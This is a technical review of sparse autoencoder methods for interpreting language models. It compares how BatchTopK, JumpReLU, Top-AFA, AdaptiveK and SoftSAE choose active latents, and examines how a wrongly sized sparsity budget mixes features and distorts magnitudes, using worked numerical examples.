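Neither test measures code or other languages separately. Llama Scope's training text includes code from GitHub, but θ produces an average of 50 latents per token only over the whole mixture, so the average on code may differ. As an invented example, if code needed 70 latents per token and accounted for 9% of the tokens, an average of 48 on everything else would still give 50 overall. Someone who used the autoencoder only on code would then see 40% more active latents than the nominal budget. Counting active latents on the text in question is an easy way to check.

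### One threshold or one per latent

A converted BatchTopK autoencoder has the same form as a JumpReLU autoencoder, except that a trained JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. Learning these thresholds takes a trick. A tiny change in θ usually leaves every magnitude as it was, so the exact derivative is zero almost everywhere. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used a method from Anthropic that replaces the derivative with an estimate:

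$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta} \approx \begin{cases} -\theta/\varepsilon & \text{if } |s - \theta| < \varepsilon/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When θ rises past a latent's score, the latent's magnitude drops from about θ to 0, a change of −θ. Dividing by ε spreads this change over a window of scores around the threshold, so latents near the threshold can raise or lower it. In BatchTopK, the ranking sets the cutoff, and no gradient reaches it.

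Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with a billion tokens each, and compared their thresholds at a range of L0 values. BatchTopK's threshold was much higher than the average JumpReLU threshold. It fell as L0 rose, as expected, since a lower threshold admits more latents. The JumpReLU thresholds rose with L0, which seems backwards.

The encoder bias offers a possible explanation. Because the bias is part of the score, a latent with encoder weights $w_i$ is active when

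$$w_i \cdot (x - b) > \theta_i - b_{\text{enc},i}$$

If θ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the bias rises from −1 to 0, the difference on the right falls from 1.5 to 0.8, so the latent is active more often despite its higher threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the JumpReLU biases increase with L0 and suggest that the thresholds rise partly to offset this.

Differences in scale may also explain part of the gap between the two kinds of threshold. The BatchTopK decoder directions have length 1, but the penalty in the JumpReLU training multiplies each magnitude by the length of its direction, which makes sense only if the lengths can vary. A threshold of 2 on a latent whose direction has length 3 corresponds to a threshold of 6 at unit length. Unless the comparison accounts for these lengths, the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

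Their main argument against a single threshold is that it can be too high for some latents and too low for others. Suppose latent A scores between 2 and 4 when its feature is present and below 0.5 when it is absent. Latent B scores between 9 and 12 when its feature is present, but overlap with other features can push it to 6 when it is absent. With θ = 4.8, A is never active, and B is active on some tokens where its feature is absent. Lowering θ to 1 would let A activate but add false activations of B, and raising it to 7 would remove B's false activations but leave A inactive. A threshold of 1 for A and 7 for B would suit both. B's false activations have magnitudes of about 5 or 6, so ignoring weak activations would not remove them.

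A single threshold also limits the accuracy of magnitudes. With unit-length directions and θ = 4.8, no active latent can have a magnitude below 4.8, so a feature whose true strength ranges from 2 to 4 is either missing or overstated. A larger encoder bias could lift the feature's scores above the threshold, but a bias of 3 would turn strengths of 2 to 4 into magnitudes of 5 to 7. Training would also reduce such a bias. The gradient reaches it only through surviving magnitudes, and when those are too high, it lowers the bias until the feature drops out again. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that biases vary much more between latents in BatchTopK than in JumpReLU. They attribute this to BatchTopK being unable to adjust the cutoff and the encoder together, but they didn't test whether the magnitudes are less accurate.

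Their evidence that a single cutoff can be wrong in both directions is indirect. They projected training inputs onto the decoder directions and plotted the distribution of the projections. A latent that mixes several features should line up with many inputs, so a narrow peak at zero suggests clean latents. A BatchTopK autoencoder had a narrower peak at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but it also had a large hump at projections above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had started to mix features, which would mean that the cutoff was too low for some latents and too high for others.

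The two designs' performance fits this account. When the team trained simple classifiers on 16 latents to detect labelled concepts, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK at high L0. The JumpReLU thresholds also differed more from latent to latent as L0 rose, so separate thresholds had more to contribute. At low L0 the two designs behaved similarly. In Bussmann's earlier comparison on the same model and layer, JumpReLU had the lower downstream loss at k = 32 and 64, which hints at an advantage at much smaller budgets. However, the two teams trained JumpReLU differently, and neither tested a BatchTopK autoencoder with separate thresholds added, which would show how much the thresholds themselves contribute.

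## 2025: what happens when the budget is the wrong size

TopK, BatchTopK and the fixed threshold distribute active latents differently, but in all three a researcher chooses the size of the budget. Researchers usually choose it from a plot of reconstruction error against L0, assuming that every budget is an acceptable compromise between the two. In *Sparse but Wrong* (circulated August 2025, published at ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that k is not a free choice. If k is below the number of features present, training distorts the decoder directions so that each contains parts of other features.

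Because the directions are wrong here, the magnitudes stay distorted even on tokens where no latent is missing. In the omitted-latent case discussed earlier, the directions were right, and a missing latent distorted the magnitudes of the others.

### Five features, then fifty

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made data sets with features they chose themselves. The smaller data set has five features with perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions. Each occurs in 40% of the samples, so a sample contains two on average, and they call this average the true L0. Feature 0 tends to occur together with each of the other four, and there are no other correlations. They used BatchTopK, whose budget doesn't have to be a whole number because it is an average.

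With a budget of 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions. With a budget of 1.8, it was initialized at the correct solution, so any change had to come from training. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 and no component of each other. When the correlation was reversed, so that feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, the component became negative. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter, because text about one is rarely about the other. The mixing grew as the budget fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

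The larger data set has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. (The frequencies given for the features, falling evenly from 34.5% to 5%, add up to 9.9, so the description probably leaves something out.) The outcome depended on the budget:

- At 11, the autoencoder learned the true features.
- At 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst.
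- At 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

A budget that is too low also does more lasting damage than one that is too high. The autoencoder ended up with the correct features when the budget started at 20 and was lowered to 11 during training, but many latents were still wrong at the end when it started at 2 and was raised to 11. Makhzani and Frey's schedule ran in the safe direction, since it lowered k during training.

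### Why training prefers the wrong directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an autoencoder with the 50 correct directions, gave it a budget of 5, and compared it with the one they had trained at that budget. The trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while the correct one had an error of 4.88. Anyone choosing between them on a plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the correct one.

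When the budget is too small, a latent that mixes two features can have a lower average error than one that matches a single feature. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and only one latent can be active per token. Half of the tokens contain only $f_1$, with strength 10, and the other half contain $f_1$ with strength 10 and $f_2$ with strength 5. A latent that points exactly along $f_1$ has no error on the first half and a squared error of 25 on the second, for an average of 12.5. A latent tilted to the unit direction $0.96\,f_1 + 0.28\,f_2$ has squared errors of 7.84 on the first half and 4 on the second, for an average of 5.92.

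Two theorems make this general. Both assume perpendicular features, an encoder that reuses the decoder's directions, and no offset or encoder bias. The first covers two features and one slot, and claims that the directions with the lowest error are mixtures whenever the two features sometimes occur together. The second covers any number of features and a TopK encoder. It claims that if some input contains more than k features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, so gradient descent moves away from it. The proof adds a small amount ε of feature $j$'s direction to latent $i$ and computes how the loss changes:

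$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j \mid A]$$

Here $A$ is the event that latent $i$ is active while feature $j$ is present but has no slot, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the true strengths. The slope is negative, so some mixing always lowers the loss.

The formula doesn't match the experiments, though. Strengths are positive, so the product $a_i a_j$ is too, and the theorem predicts positive mixing however the features are correlated. In the five-feature runs, uncorrelated features did not mix at all, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the sign of the slope follows the correlation, but the formula doesn't account for this.

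The offset $b$, which the trained autoencoders have but the theorems leave out, probably explains the difference. Suppose a second feature of strength 5 occurs on half of all tokens and never gets a slot. The offset can supply 2.5 along its direction on every token. If the first latent is active on half of the tokens and the two features are independent, the remainder of the second feature averages zero when the first latent is active, so tilting the latent doesn't help. If the second feature is present on 80% of the tokens where the first latent is active, the remainder there averages 0.8 × 5 − 2.5 = +1.5, and a positive tilt helps. At 20% it averages −1.5, and a negative tilt helps. This matches the pattern in the experiments.

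The offset also complicates the comparison of 2.73 with 4.88, because the correct autoencoder had none, but it can't explain the whole gap. If a feature occurs in a share $p$ of the samples, an offset can remove at most a share $p$ of the error caused by leaving that feature out. Even the most frequent feature occurs in only about a third of the samples, so the correct dictionary's error would stay above 3 with an offset.

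The experiments test only BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the results to carry over to TopK because it is so similar to BatchTopK. However, the second theorem's condition applies to each input rather than to the average. If the five features occurred independently, 32% of the samples would contain three or more of them, so TopK with k = 2 would cut real features even though 2 is the true L0. At the same budget, BatchTopK gives those samples more slots and cuts almost nothing. By this argument, TopK has some pressure towards mixing features at any k below the largest number of features on a token.

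### A magnitude that blends two strengths

A latent that points along $0.96\,f_1 + 0.28\,f_2$ has a score that depends on both features. If its encoder reads the same direction, the score is 0.96 times the strength of the first feature plus 0.28 times the strength of the second:

| Token | Strength of first feature | Strength of second feature | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9.6 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 10.0 |
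| C | 10 | 5 | 11.0 |

The latent is more active on token B than on token A, although the first feature is stronger on A. No penalty has shrunk the magnitudes, and if this is the only active latent, refinement leaves all three unchanged, because each is already the best fit for the latent's direction.

A negative component in a latent's direction produces what looks like shrinkage. With the direction $0.96\,f_1 - 0.28\,f_2$, the latent's magnitude is 9.6 on token A but 8.2 on token C, even though the first feature has a strength of 10 on both. Multiplying all of this latent's magnitudes by a constant to correct the shortfall on C would make the magnitude on A too high.

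Adding the missing latent doesn't correct the values either. If a second latent points exactly along the second feature and is active on token C, refinement gives 10.4 for the first latent and 2.1 for the second. The reconstruction is perfect, but the second latent's value is less than half the second feature's strength of 5, because the first latent already accounts for the rest. In the earlier example with strengths 10 and 4, the directions were correct and refinement recovered the true values.

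Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect, but did not test, that mixing also explains some disappointing attempts at steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The added vector would combine several features in ways that may never have occurred in the model's training.

### Gemma 2 2B and the search for the right budget

On a real model there is no list of true features to compare with, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a measure that uses only the autoencoder. They chose the average cosine similarity, in absolute value, over all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions:

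$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

If many latents take in part of the same feature, they become more similar to each other. Two latents that each have a component of 0.28 along a shared feature, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine similarity of 0.08. In the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when the features shared only 40 dimensions, so their directions had to overlap.

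They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B at a range of budgets. As a second check, they used sparse probing, which tests simple classifiers on a few latents, on more than 100 tasks. On both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked at about the same L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

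On that basis they claim that most autoencoders in use have too low an L0. Most of the open autoencoders they checked on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, had a listed L0 below 100, whereas they estimated the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at 200 to 250. Llama Scope's L0 of 50 and the budgets of at most 64 that Bussmann's team used at the same Gemma layer are also low. If the claim is right, the magnitudes in those autoencoders are blends like those in the table above, and better allocation or refinement would not separate them.

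The evidence that L0 is set too low is stronger than the evidence that it should be 200. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the curve drops steeply and then becomes nearly flat as L0 rises, with its lowest point somewhere in the flat stretch. The probing peak agrees with the bend where the steep part ends, which the researchers read off the plot, but the toy result concerned the minimum. They say the measure is more reliable for ruling out a clearly wrong L0 than for finding the best one. The survey also mixes models and dictionary sizes, and their toy results show that the right L0 is lower for a smaller dictionary.

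The measure has another weakness on real models. It counts similarity between directions as a sign of mixing, which is correct when the planted features are perpendicular or overlap only by chance. But a language model may well give related concepts similar directions, in which case the budget with the least similar directions might not be the one with the correct directions.

Probing is a weak second witness. Three later results bear on it:

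- Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that this set of probing tasks was the most reliable of the quality measures he audited. But at 16 latents, the number in at least some of the budget comparisons, three training seeds each picked a different winner among four close variants of one design. Budgets of 10 and 200 differ far more than those variants did, so the peak is probably real, but its exact position is less certain.
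- Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze parts of autoencoders at random values and trained the rest. On a smaller probing benchmark these scored 0.69, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. A score that changes so little when the directions are random can't say much about whether they are correct.
- In synthetic data, which the next part covers, a higher L0 makes latents miss fewer occurrences of their feature but also adds false ones. This alone could produce a peak at some middle budget, with no change in the directions.

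JumpReLU offers another way to find the budget. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the 50-feature data with a wide range of penalty strengths, and many ended with an L0 close to 11. This is probably because latents score high when their feature is present and near zero when it is absent. Any threshold in that gap gives the same L0, and a somewhat stronger penalty could lower it only by turning off latents whose features are present, which would hurt reconstruction. Language-model features may not have such a clean gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to adjust a BatchTopK autoencoder's budget automatically during training by following $c_{\text{dec}}$, which worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on real models.

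### One true L0?

All of this assumes there is one correct L0. *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a forum post that makes the same argument from a toy model, states outright that only the true L0 is valid. The paper is more careful, since it also questions using a single cutoff for all latents.

The right budget also depends on the dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 25 latents on the 50 planted features, the best budget was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features present at once. Even at that budget, the latents mixed in parts of the features that had no latent, an effect *Feature Hedging* attributes to narrow dictionaries. Autoencoders for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, so the right budget should reduce this mixing but not eliminate it.

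Even the right budget is not always enough in synthetic data. Korznikov's team generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted a feature as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally frequent, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, though it still explained about 67% of the variance. With realistic frequencies, where a few features are common and most are rare, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7% to 9%.

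The researchers suggest that TopK did better because its hard limit leaves training less room for alternative solutions. Based on the theorem, one would expect TopK to do worse, since at the true average it cuts real features on about half of the samples. However, the 0.8 criterion is loose enough that the tilted latent in the table, which has a cosine of 0.96 with its main feature, would count as found.

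### Do the planted strengths come back?

A sparse autoencoder that found 99.9% of the directions in that data would still get the magnitudes wrong. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.1. When 20 features of strength near 1 are present, the inner product between the activation and the latent for an absent feature varies by about 0.5 around zero. Of the roughly 3,180 latents whose features are absent, nearly 60 would score above 1 by chance, as high as a typical feature that is present. If the encoder scores latents by inner product, about 13 of the 20 slots would go to absent features. An encoder with its own weights could hardly do better, because the features point evenly in all directions.

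*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the largest standard test with planted features, has no score for how accurately SAEs recover feature strengths. It generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, hierarchies (a feature for a dog breed occurs only if the one for dogs does) and about 34 features present on average. It assigns a strength to every feature that occurs, but scores only how well the directions match, whether each latent is active at the right times, and how much variance the reconstruction explains. It tests BatchTopK but not per-token TopK.

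The timing scores are still relevant, because a latent that is active at the wrong time has the wrong magnitude. The best design was Matryoshka, a BatchTopK variant in which the first few latents must also reconstruct the input on their own. It reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels reached 0.974. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had nearly equal scores at budgets of 20 and 25. When the planted strengths varied more, F1 fell for every design, because weak occurrences became hard to tell from overlap with other features. In that setting the old L1 autoencoder matched the true directions best, and the researchers don't know why.

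In October 2026, Choi, Lim and colleagues tested strengths directly in *Beyond SAEs*. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions. All were equally frequent, and a sample contained 60 on average. They trained TopK with k = 60 and one latent per feature, matched latents to features, and correlated the latents' magnitudes with the planted strengths. They then kept the decoder fixed and searched for the best strengths on each sample separately. This search is freer than refinement because it can also change which latents are active.

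| Planted features | Match of directions | Correlation of strengths, encoder | Correlation of strengths, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

In the first row, the budget and the directions are nearly right, but the encoder's magnitudes are still noticeably off. The search recovers much of the difference, so the encoder causes that part of the error. In the last two rows, the directions are wrong and no choice of magnitudes helps, though TopK still explained 40% of the variance. The table's correlations ignore scale, so a latent whose values were all 20% too low would get the same score.

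An L1 autoencoder trained on the 3,072 features matched their directions as well as TopK did (0.983). Its strengths were slightly worse than TopK's straight from the encoder (0.833) but better than TopK's after the search (0.975). One possible reason is that the search left TopK with exactly 60 active latents on every sample, although the number of features present varies by about 8 either side of 60. The L1 autoencoder's number of active latents could vary.

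## 2025 and 2026: letting the input decide how many latents stay

TopK uses the same number of latents on every input, and BatchTopK varies the number only through one cutoff shared by all tokens. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 choose a separate k for each input. Top-AFA derives k from the length of the activation vector, AdaptiveK from an estimate of how complex the text is, and SoftSAE from a small network that learns k during training. Top-AFA is the most relevant to magnitudes because it is based on a claim about how large they should be.

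### Comparing the length of the magnitudes with the length of the input

Lee and colleagues use the norm of the input to estimate the norm of the vector of true strengths, and call the estimate the approximate feature activation (AFA). The estimate relies on their theorem from earlier, under which the two norms are nearly equal if $ε(h − 1)$ is close to zero, where $h$ is the number of latents and $ε$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions.

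Lee's team drew "ZF plots" to compare trained autoencoders with this estimate. Each point represents one of 1,000 text sequences and shows the lengths of an activation vector and its list of magnitudes. A dashed line marks equal lengths. They call an input over-activated if its list is longer than the activation and under-activated if it is shorter.

They applied the method to two published sets of autoencoders, one for GPT-2 small, trained with an L1 penalty, and Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU. Neither set uses TopK. They show how far the autoencoders were over- or under-activated only in layer-by-layer plots, and give no average or percentage for either set.

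They do convert each point's distance from the line into a score:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{LBO}} = \frac{\big|\,\|x\|^2 - \|z\|^2\,\big|}{(h-1)\,\|z\|^2}$$

Lee and colleagues interpret this score as the least overlap that any decoder must have to account for the two lengths, so a high score would mean that no nearly perpendicular dictionary could explain the activation. But the scores are too small to show that. On an over-activated input, the score can't exceed 1/(h − 1), which is 0.00008 for 12,288 latents, while any 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions already include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.035 (by the Welch bound). An under-activated input would have to be about 21 times as long as its list of magnitudes for the score to reach 0.035. The score can still rank inputs by how far the lengths differ, and it ranked the best and worst layers differently from reconstruction error.

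### Why the theorem sets no upper limit

The ZF plots include a shaded band for the theorem's margin of error. The band has an upper edge only if ε(h − 1) is below 1, which for 24,576 latents requires ε below 0.00004. The paper's formula for the overlap that 768 dimensions allow, $\sqrt{20 \ln h / 768}$, gives about 0.51, more than 12,000 times that limit. The theorem's lower limit still exists, but it allows the list to have less than 1% of the input's length.

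A better dictionary can't solve this. Whenever there are more directions than dimensions, some combination of them adds up to zero. For example, three unit directions in a plane, 120° apart, sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three magnitudes doesn't change the reconstruction, but it makes the list of magnitudes longer, without limit. The length of the input therefore can't cap the length of the list, and ε(h − 1) is at least 1 for every dictionary with more latents than dimensions. (For the three directions, it is 0.5 × 2 = 1.) Superposition requires such a dictionary, so the upper limit never applies in the case the theorem is meant for.

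The proof is loose partly because it allows for all latents being active at once. Counting only the active ones replaces h − 1 with L0 − 1, which greatly relaxes the requirement on ε, but not enough. With 32 active latents, ε would still have to be below 0.032, and 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions can't all be that close to perpendicular.

Typical overlaps are much less harmful than the worst case, because positive and negative cosines mostly cancel. For 32 equally strong latents with random directions in 768 dimensions, the two lengths usually differ by only 2% or 3%. So we can expect roughly equal lengths if the active latents are unrelated, and a large gap does need an explanation. There are several candidates:

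- Related latents are active together. In the earlier example with strengths 3 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the correct list has a length of 3.6 and the input 4.5.
- The reconstruction is incomplete, so the list lacks the strengths of the missing features.
- A penalty has shrunk the magnitudes.
- The offset does part of the work. If it supplies half of the input's squared length, a perfect list is only about 71% as long as the input, unless the comparison subtracts the offset first.
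- Active latents partly cancel each other. Two latents 120° apart, each with magnitude 5, reconstruct an input of length 5 from a list of length 7.1.
- The encoder's scores are too high.

The first four all make the list shorter than the input, so under-activation is weak evidence of shrinkage. Over-activation is more informative because neither shrinkage nor missing features can cause it, so the likely causes are cancelling latents and inflated scores. Refinement could tell these apart, since it would lower inflated magnitudes but leave cancelling ones unchanged if they already fit the input. Without the theorem, a ZF plot can identify autoencoders that deserve this check, but it can't show which magnitudes are wrong.

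### Top-AFA: adding latents until the lengths match

Top-AFA turns the estimate into a selection rule:

1. Subtract a learned offset from the activation and measure the length of the result, which is the target.
2. Compute the scores, set negative ones to zero and multiply each by the length of its decoder direction.
3. Sort the results from largest to smallest and compute the length of the list after each one.
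4. Keep the number of latents at which this length is closest to the target.

Suppose an activation contains a single feature of strength 9, and overlap gives four other latents scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. If the encoder correctly scores the feature at 9, its latent reaches the target by itself, so top-AFA keeps only that one, whereas TopK with k = 3 would also keep the latents at 1.2 and 0.9. But if the encoder returns 8.8, an error of about 2%, all five latents together reach a length of only 8.95, so top-AFA keeps the four spurious latents too.

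Related features cause the same problem. With the correct magnitudes of 3 and 2, the reconstruction is already perfect, but the list is 0.9 shorter than the input, so top-AFA adds latents whose features are absent to make up the difference.

Training also adds a penalty on the difference between the two lengths, $\lambda(\|z\| - \|x\|)^2$. This again pushes the magnitudes, but towards a target length instead of towards zero. Lee and colleagues did not use ε_LBO as the penalty because its numerator contains the factor $\|x\| + \|z\|$, which training could reduce by shrinking the magnitudes. With their preferred weight of 1/32, the distortion is small. In the example with strengths 3 and 2, the best magnitudes become about 3.02 and 2.00.

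They trained autoencoders with 12,288 latents on layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small. These are some of the results for layer 6, in order of L0:

| Method | Setting | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | k = 32 | 32 | 0.0628 |
| BatchTopK | k = 256 | 256 | 0.0237 |
| Top-AFA | λ = 1/128 | 315 | 0.1321 |
| BatchTopK | k = 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.000165 |
| Top-AFA | λ = 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.0291 |
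| Top-AFA | λ = 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.000164 |
| BatchTopK | k = 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.000208 |

The team's claim that top-AFA matches or outperforms TopK and BatchTopK is based on runs like the one with λ = 1/32, but BatchTopK reaches practically the same error as that run with half as many latents. With 315 latents, top-AFA's error is more than five times that of BatchTopK with 256, and twice that of BatchTopK with 32. On layers 7 and 8, top-AFA's best runs also needed about 2,000 latents, and were slightly worse than the best baseline on layer 7 and slightly better on layer 8.

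With 2,037 active latents and only 768 entries in the activation, the reconstruction doesn't determine unique magnitudes. There are at least 1,269 independent ways to adjust the magnitudes without changing the reconstruction, and fixing the length of the magnitude vector removes only one of them. A match between that length and the activation's length isn't evidence of accurate magnitudes here either, because top-AFA picks the active set to produce that match.

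Top-AFA removes the need to choose k but still requires a value for λ. On layer 6, changing λ between 1/128 and 1/16 moved L0 from 315 to 2,344. Lee and colleagues list as an open question why weights other than 1/32 give worse results.

### AdaptiveK: more latents for harder text

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, start from the idea that complex text needs more latents. They set k as follows:

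1. GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, rates passages for complexity from 0 to 10, using criteria such as vocabulary, sentence structure and density of ideas.
2. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, learns to predict the rating from the activation of the passage's last token. On Pythia-70m, its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings.
3. An S-shaped function turns the predicted rating $c$ into a number of latents between 20 and 320:

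$$k = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-6(c/10 - 0.5)}}$$

A predicted rating of 3.18 gives k = 95, and 9.19 gives k = 298. The autoencoder then keeps the k highest scores, as TopK does. The probe stays frozen until the last tenth of the training steps, when it trains together with the autoencoder.

On eight language models, from Pythia-70m to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction error than TopK, BatchTopK and five other designs at comparable L0. But the team's ablations suggest that adapting k contributes little. On Gemma 2 2B, they varied the steepness of the S-curve. With the flattest curve, k ranged from 143 to 225 and averaged 188, and explained variance was 73.8%. With the steepest, k ranged from 58 to 315 and averaged 232, and explained variance was 74.2%. The higher average alone should have added about one percentage point, judging by another of their experiments,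 in which about 100 more latents added 2.5 points. Spreading k more widely therefore brought no visible gain and may have done some harm.

Training was also very short. Each design had a dictionary of 16,384 latents but trained on only 250,000 activations, or about 120 steps. Bussmann's team used a billion tokens. The comparison may therefore show which design learns fastest at the start rather than which ends up best.

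The complexity rating also applies to a whole passage, while the autoencoder reconstructs the activation of a single token. A full stop at the end of a physics paper can get a large budget because the preceding text is difficult, even if its own activation needs few latents.

The AdaptiveK loss includes an L1 penalty, $0.005\,\|z\|_1/\|x\|$, although Yao and colleagues say their method avoids the feature suppression that such penalties cause. By the one-latent calculation, this penalty lowers each magnitude by $0.0025/\|x\|$. If an input of length 1 were made up of 200 equal, perpendicular features, each magnitude would be about 0.07 and would shrink by 3.5%. With the same features scaled up to length 10, each would shrink by 0.035%.

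The reported lengths show no overall shrinkage. If a reconstruction has the right scale, its length divided by the input's length equals the cosine similarity between the two, because the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction. On Gemma 2 2B, the average length ratio was 0.921 and the average cosine similarity 0.909, so the reconstructions were, if anything, about 1% too long. Yao's team also report a "relative reconstruction bias" of 0.9995, presumably the Gated paper's γ, where 1 means no bias. But they give these figures only for AdaptiveK, and plain TopK should have almost no average bias either. Errors in individual magnitudes that cancel on average would not show up in these figures.

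### SoftSAE: learning k by gradient descent

With ordinary TopK, training can't learn k. A small change in k either leaves the active set as it was or suddenly adds a latent, so there is no useful gradient. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, replace the selection during most of training with a smooth version:

1. A small network with one hidden layer takes the activation as input and outputs a number $\hat{k}$ between 0 and twice the intended average.
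2. The encoder computes the scores and sets negative ones to zero.
3. A soft top-k operation gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1. The highest scores get weights close to 1, the lowest get weights close to 0, and all the weights add up to $\hat{k}$.
4. The decoder uses weight times score as the magnitude.
5. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty that rises as the average $\hat{k}$ approaches and exceeds the intended budget.

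The weights change smoothly with $\hat{k}$, so the gradient reaches the small network, which can learn to increase $\hat{k}$ where extra latents reduce the error most. At inference, SoftSAE rounds $\hat{k}$ and applies an ordinary top-k.

The same score can therefore produce different magnitudes in training and at inference. A latent with a score of 5 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 3 in soft training, but 5 or 0 afterwards. The team limited the difference by making the weights nearly binary, but training could then pass information through latents with tiny weights, which hardly count towards the budget. They therefore froze the small network and switched to the ordinary top-k for the last 10,000 of about 146,000 steps on Gemma 2 2B. This gave the encoder about 7% of training to adapt its scores to the rule used at inference, and the team didn't test whether any distortion remained.

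They compared SoftSAE with existing designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents:

| Budget | BatchTopK L0 | BatchTopK explained variance | SoftSAE L0 | SoftSAE explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.5 | 83.1% | 18.0 | 82.1% |
| 80 | 75.6 | 88.2% | 74.4 | 87.4% |
| 160 | 150.6 | 90.4% | 152.7 | 89.1% |
| 320 | 302.3 | 92.8% | 302.4 | 92.0% |

SoftSAE was slightly worse than BatchTopK at every budget. On image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, the two were nearly equal. These results make sense because BatchTopK already gives complex tokens more latents, and a separately chosen k can at best match its total error when directions are perpendicular and scores are accurate.

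A learned k could do better where scores are misleading. Stępień and colleagues argue that an autoencoder shouldn't always use every high-scoring latent, because several high scores on one input may reflect redundancy or noise. Their examples suggest that $\hat{k}$ follows complexity to some extent. Photographs of a single bird against a plain background got some of the lowest values, and images containing text got some of the highest. However, covering part of an image with a black rectangle lowered $\hat{k}$ less than blurring did, so the network probably also responds to sharp edges that carry no meaning.

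There is some indirect evidence that SoftSAE improved magnitudes at large budgets. Feature absorption, which can lower a latent's magnitude or switch it off, was less common in SoftSAE than in TopK and BatchTopK at budgets of 40 or more. At a budget of 320, the absorption score was 0.029 for SoftSAE, 0.048 for TopK and 0.072 for BatchTopK. At a budget of 20, TopK had less absorption than SoftSAE. The Matryoshka design, which doesn't learn k, had less absorption than all three at every budget except 320.

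None of the three teams re-fitted the magnitudes while keeping the set of active latents fixed, or compared the magnitudes with the known strengths of planted features. Better reconstruction at equal L0 therefore doesn't show that these methods make the remaining magnitudes more accurate, because the gain could come from the choice of latents or from their directions.

### Putting a penalty back in front of TopK

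An input-dependent k changes how many scores TopK keeps. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, keep k fixed and change the scores themselves, by restoring a sparsity penalty that acts before the selection. They tested two versions separately on autoencoders with 8,192 latents, trained on embeddings from three image models:

- An L1 penalty on the scores that TopK rejects. On the complex token with scores of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4.5 and k = 3, it would lower the 5 and the 4.5.
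- A penalty on the sum of all the scores divided by the length of the list of scores. Doubling every score leaves this ratio unchanged, so training can't reduce it by shrinking everything.

Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects for at least one image in the batch. Without this restriction, the L1 version raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 in one run on CLIP.

Both penalties made latents more selective. For CLIP on ImageNet with k = 64, the similarity score for images that activate the same latent rose from 0.464 to 0.505 with the L1 penalty and to 0.483 with the ratio penalty. Explained variance stayed at about 82%, partly because the team chose the penalty strength that raised selectivity most while keeping reconstruction on par with plain TopK.

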